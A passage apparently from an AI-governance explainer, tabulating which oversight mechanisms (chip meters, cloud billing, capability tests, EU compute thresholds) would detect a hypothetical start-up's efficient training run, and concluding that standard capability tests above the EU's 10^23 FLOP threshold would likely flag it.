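| Ceiling on pretraining loss | that the model is near or past the ceiling | during training, if the start-up has joined and lets someone measure |
| Capability tests | what the finished model can do | after training, if testers know it exists |
| Rules for large companies | nothing | only once the start-up has grown |
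| Cloud billing records | that one customer used about 62,000 chip-hours | during the run, though the amount is unremarkable |
| Meters on chips | the exact FLOP count, below every proposed ban | during the run, once such chips exist |
| Monitoring of inference | suspicious use | after release, and only on a provider's servers |
| Limits on research | the experiments behind the recipe | before the run, if they were large and the start-up didn't simply copy the result |

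The run would cross only one compute threshold, the EU's lower one of 10²³ FLOP, and that rule would apply only if the start-up offered its model in Europe. The paperwork alone wouldn't show that the model was unusual, but a short set of standard capability tests for every model above that threshold probably would. The European Commission could then designate the model as posing a systemic risk.
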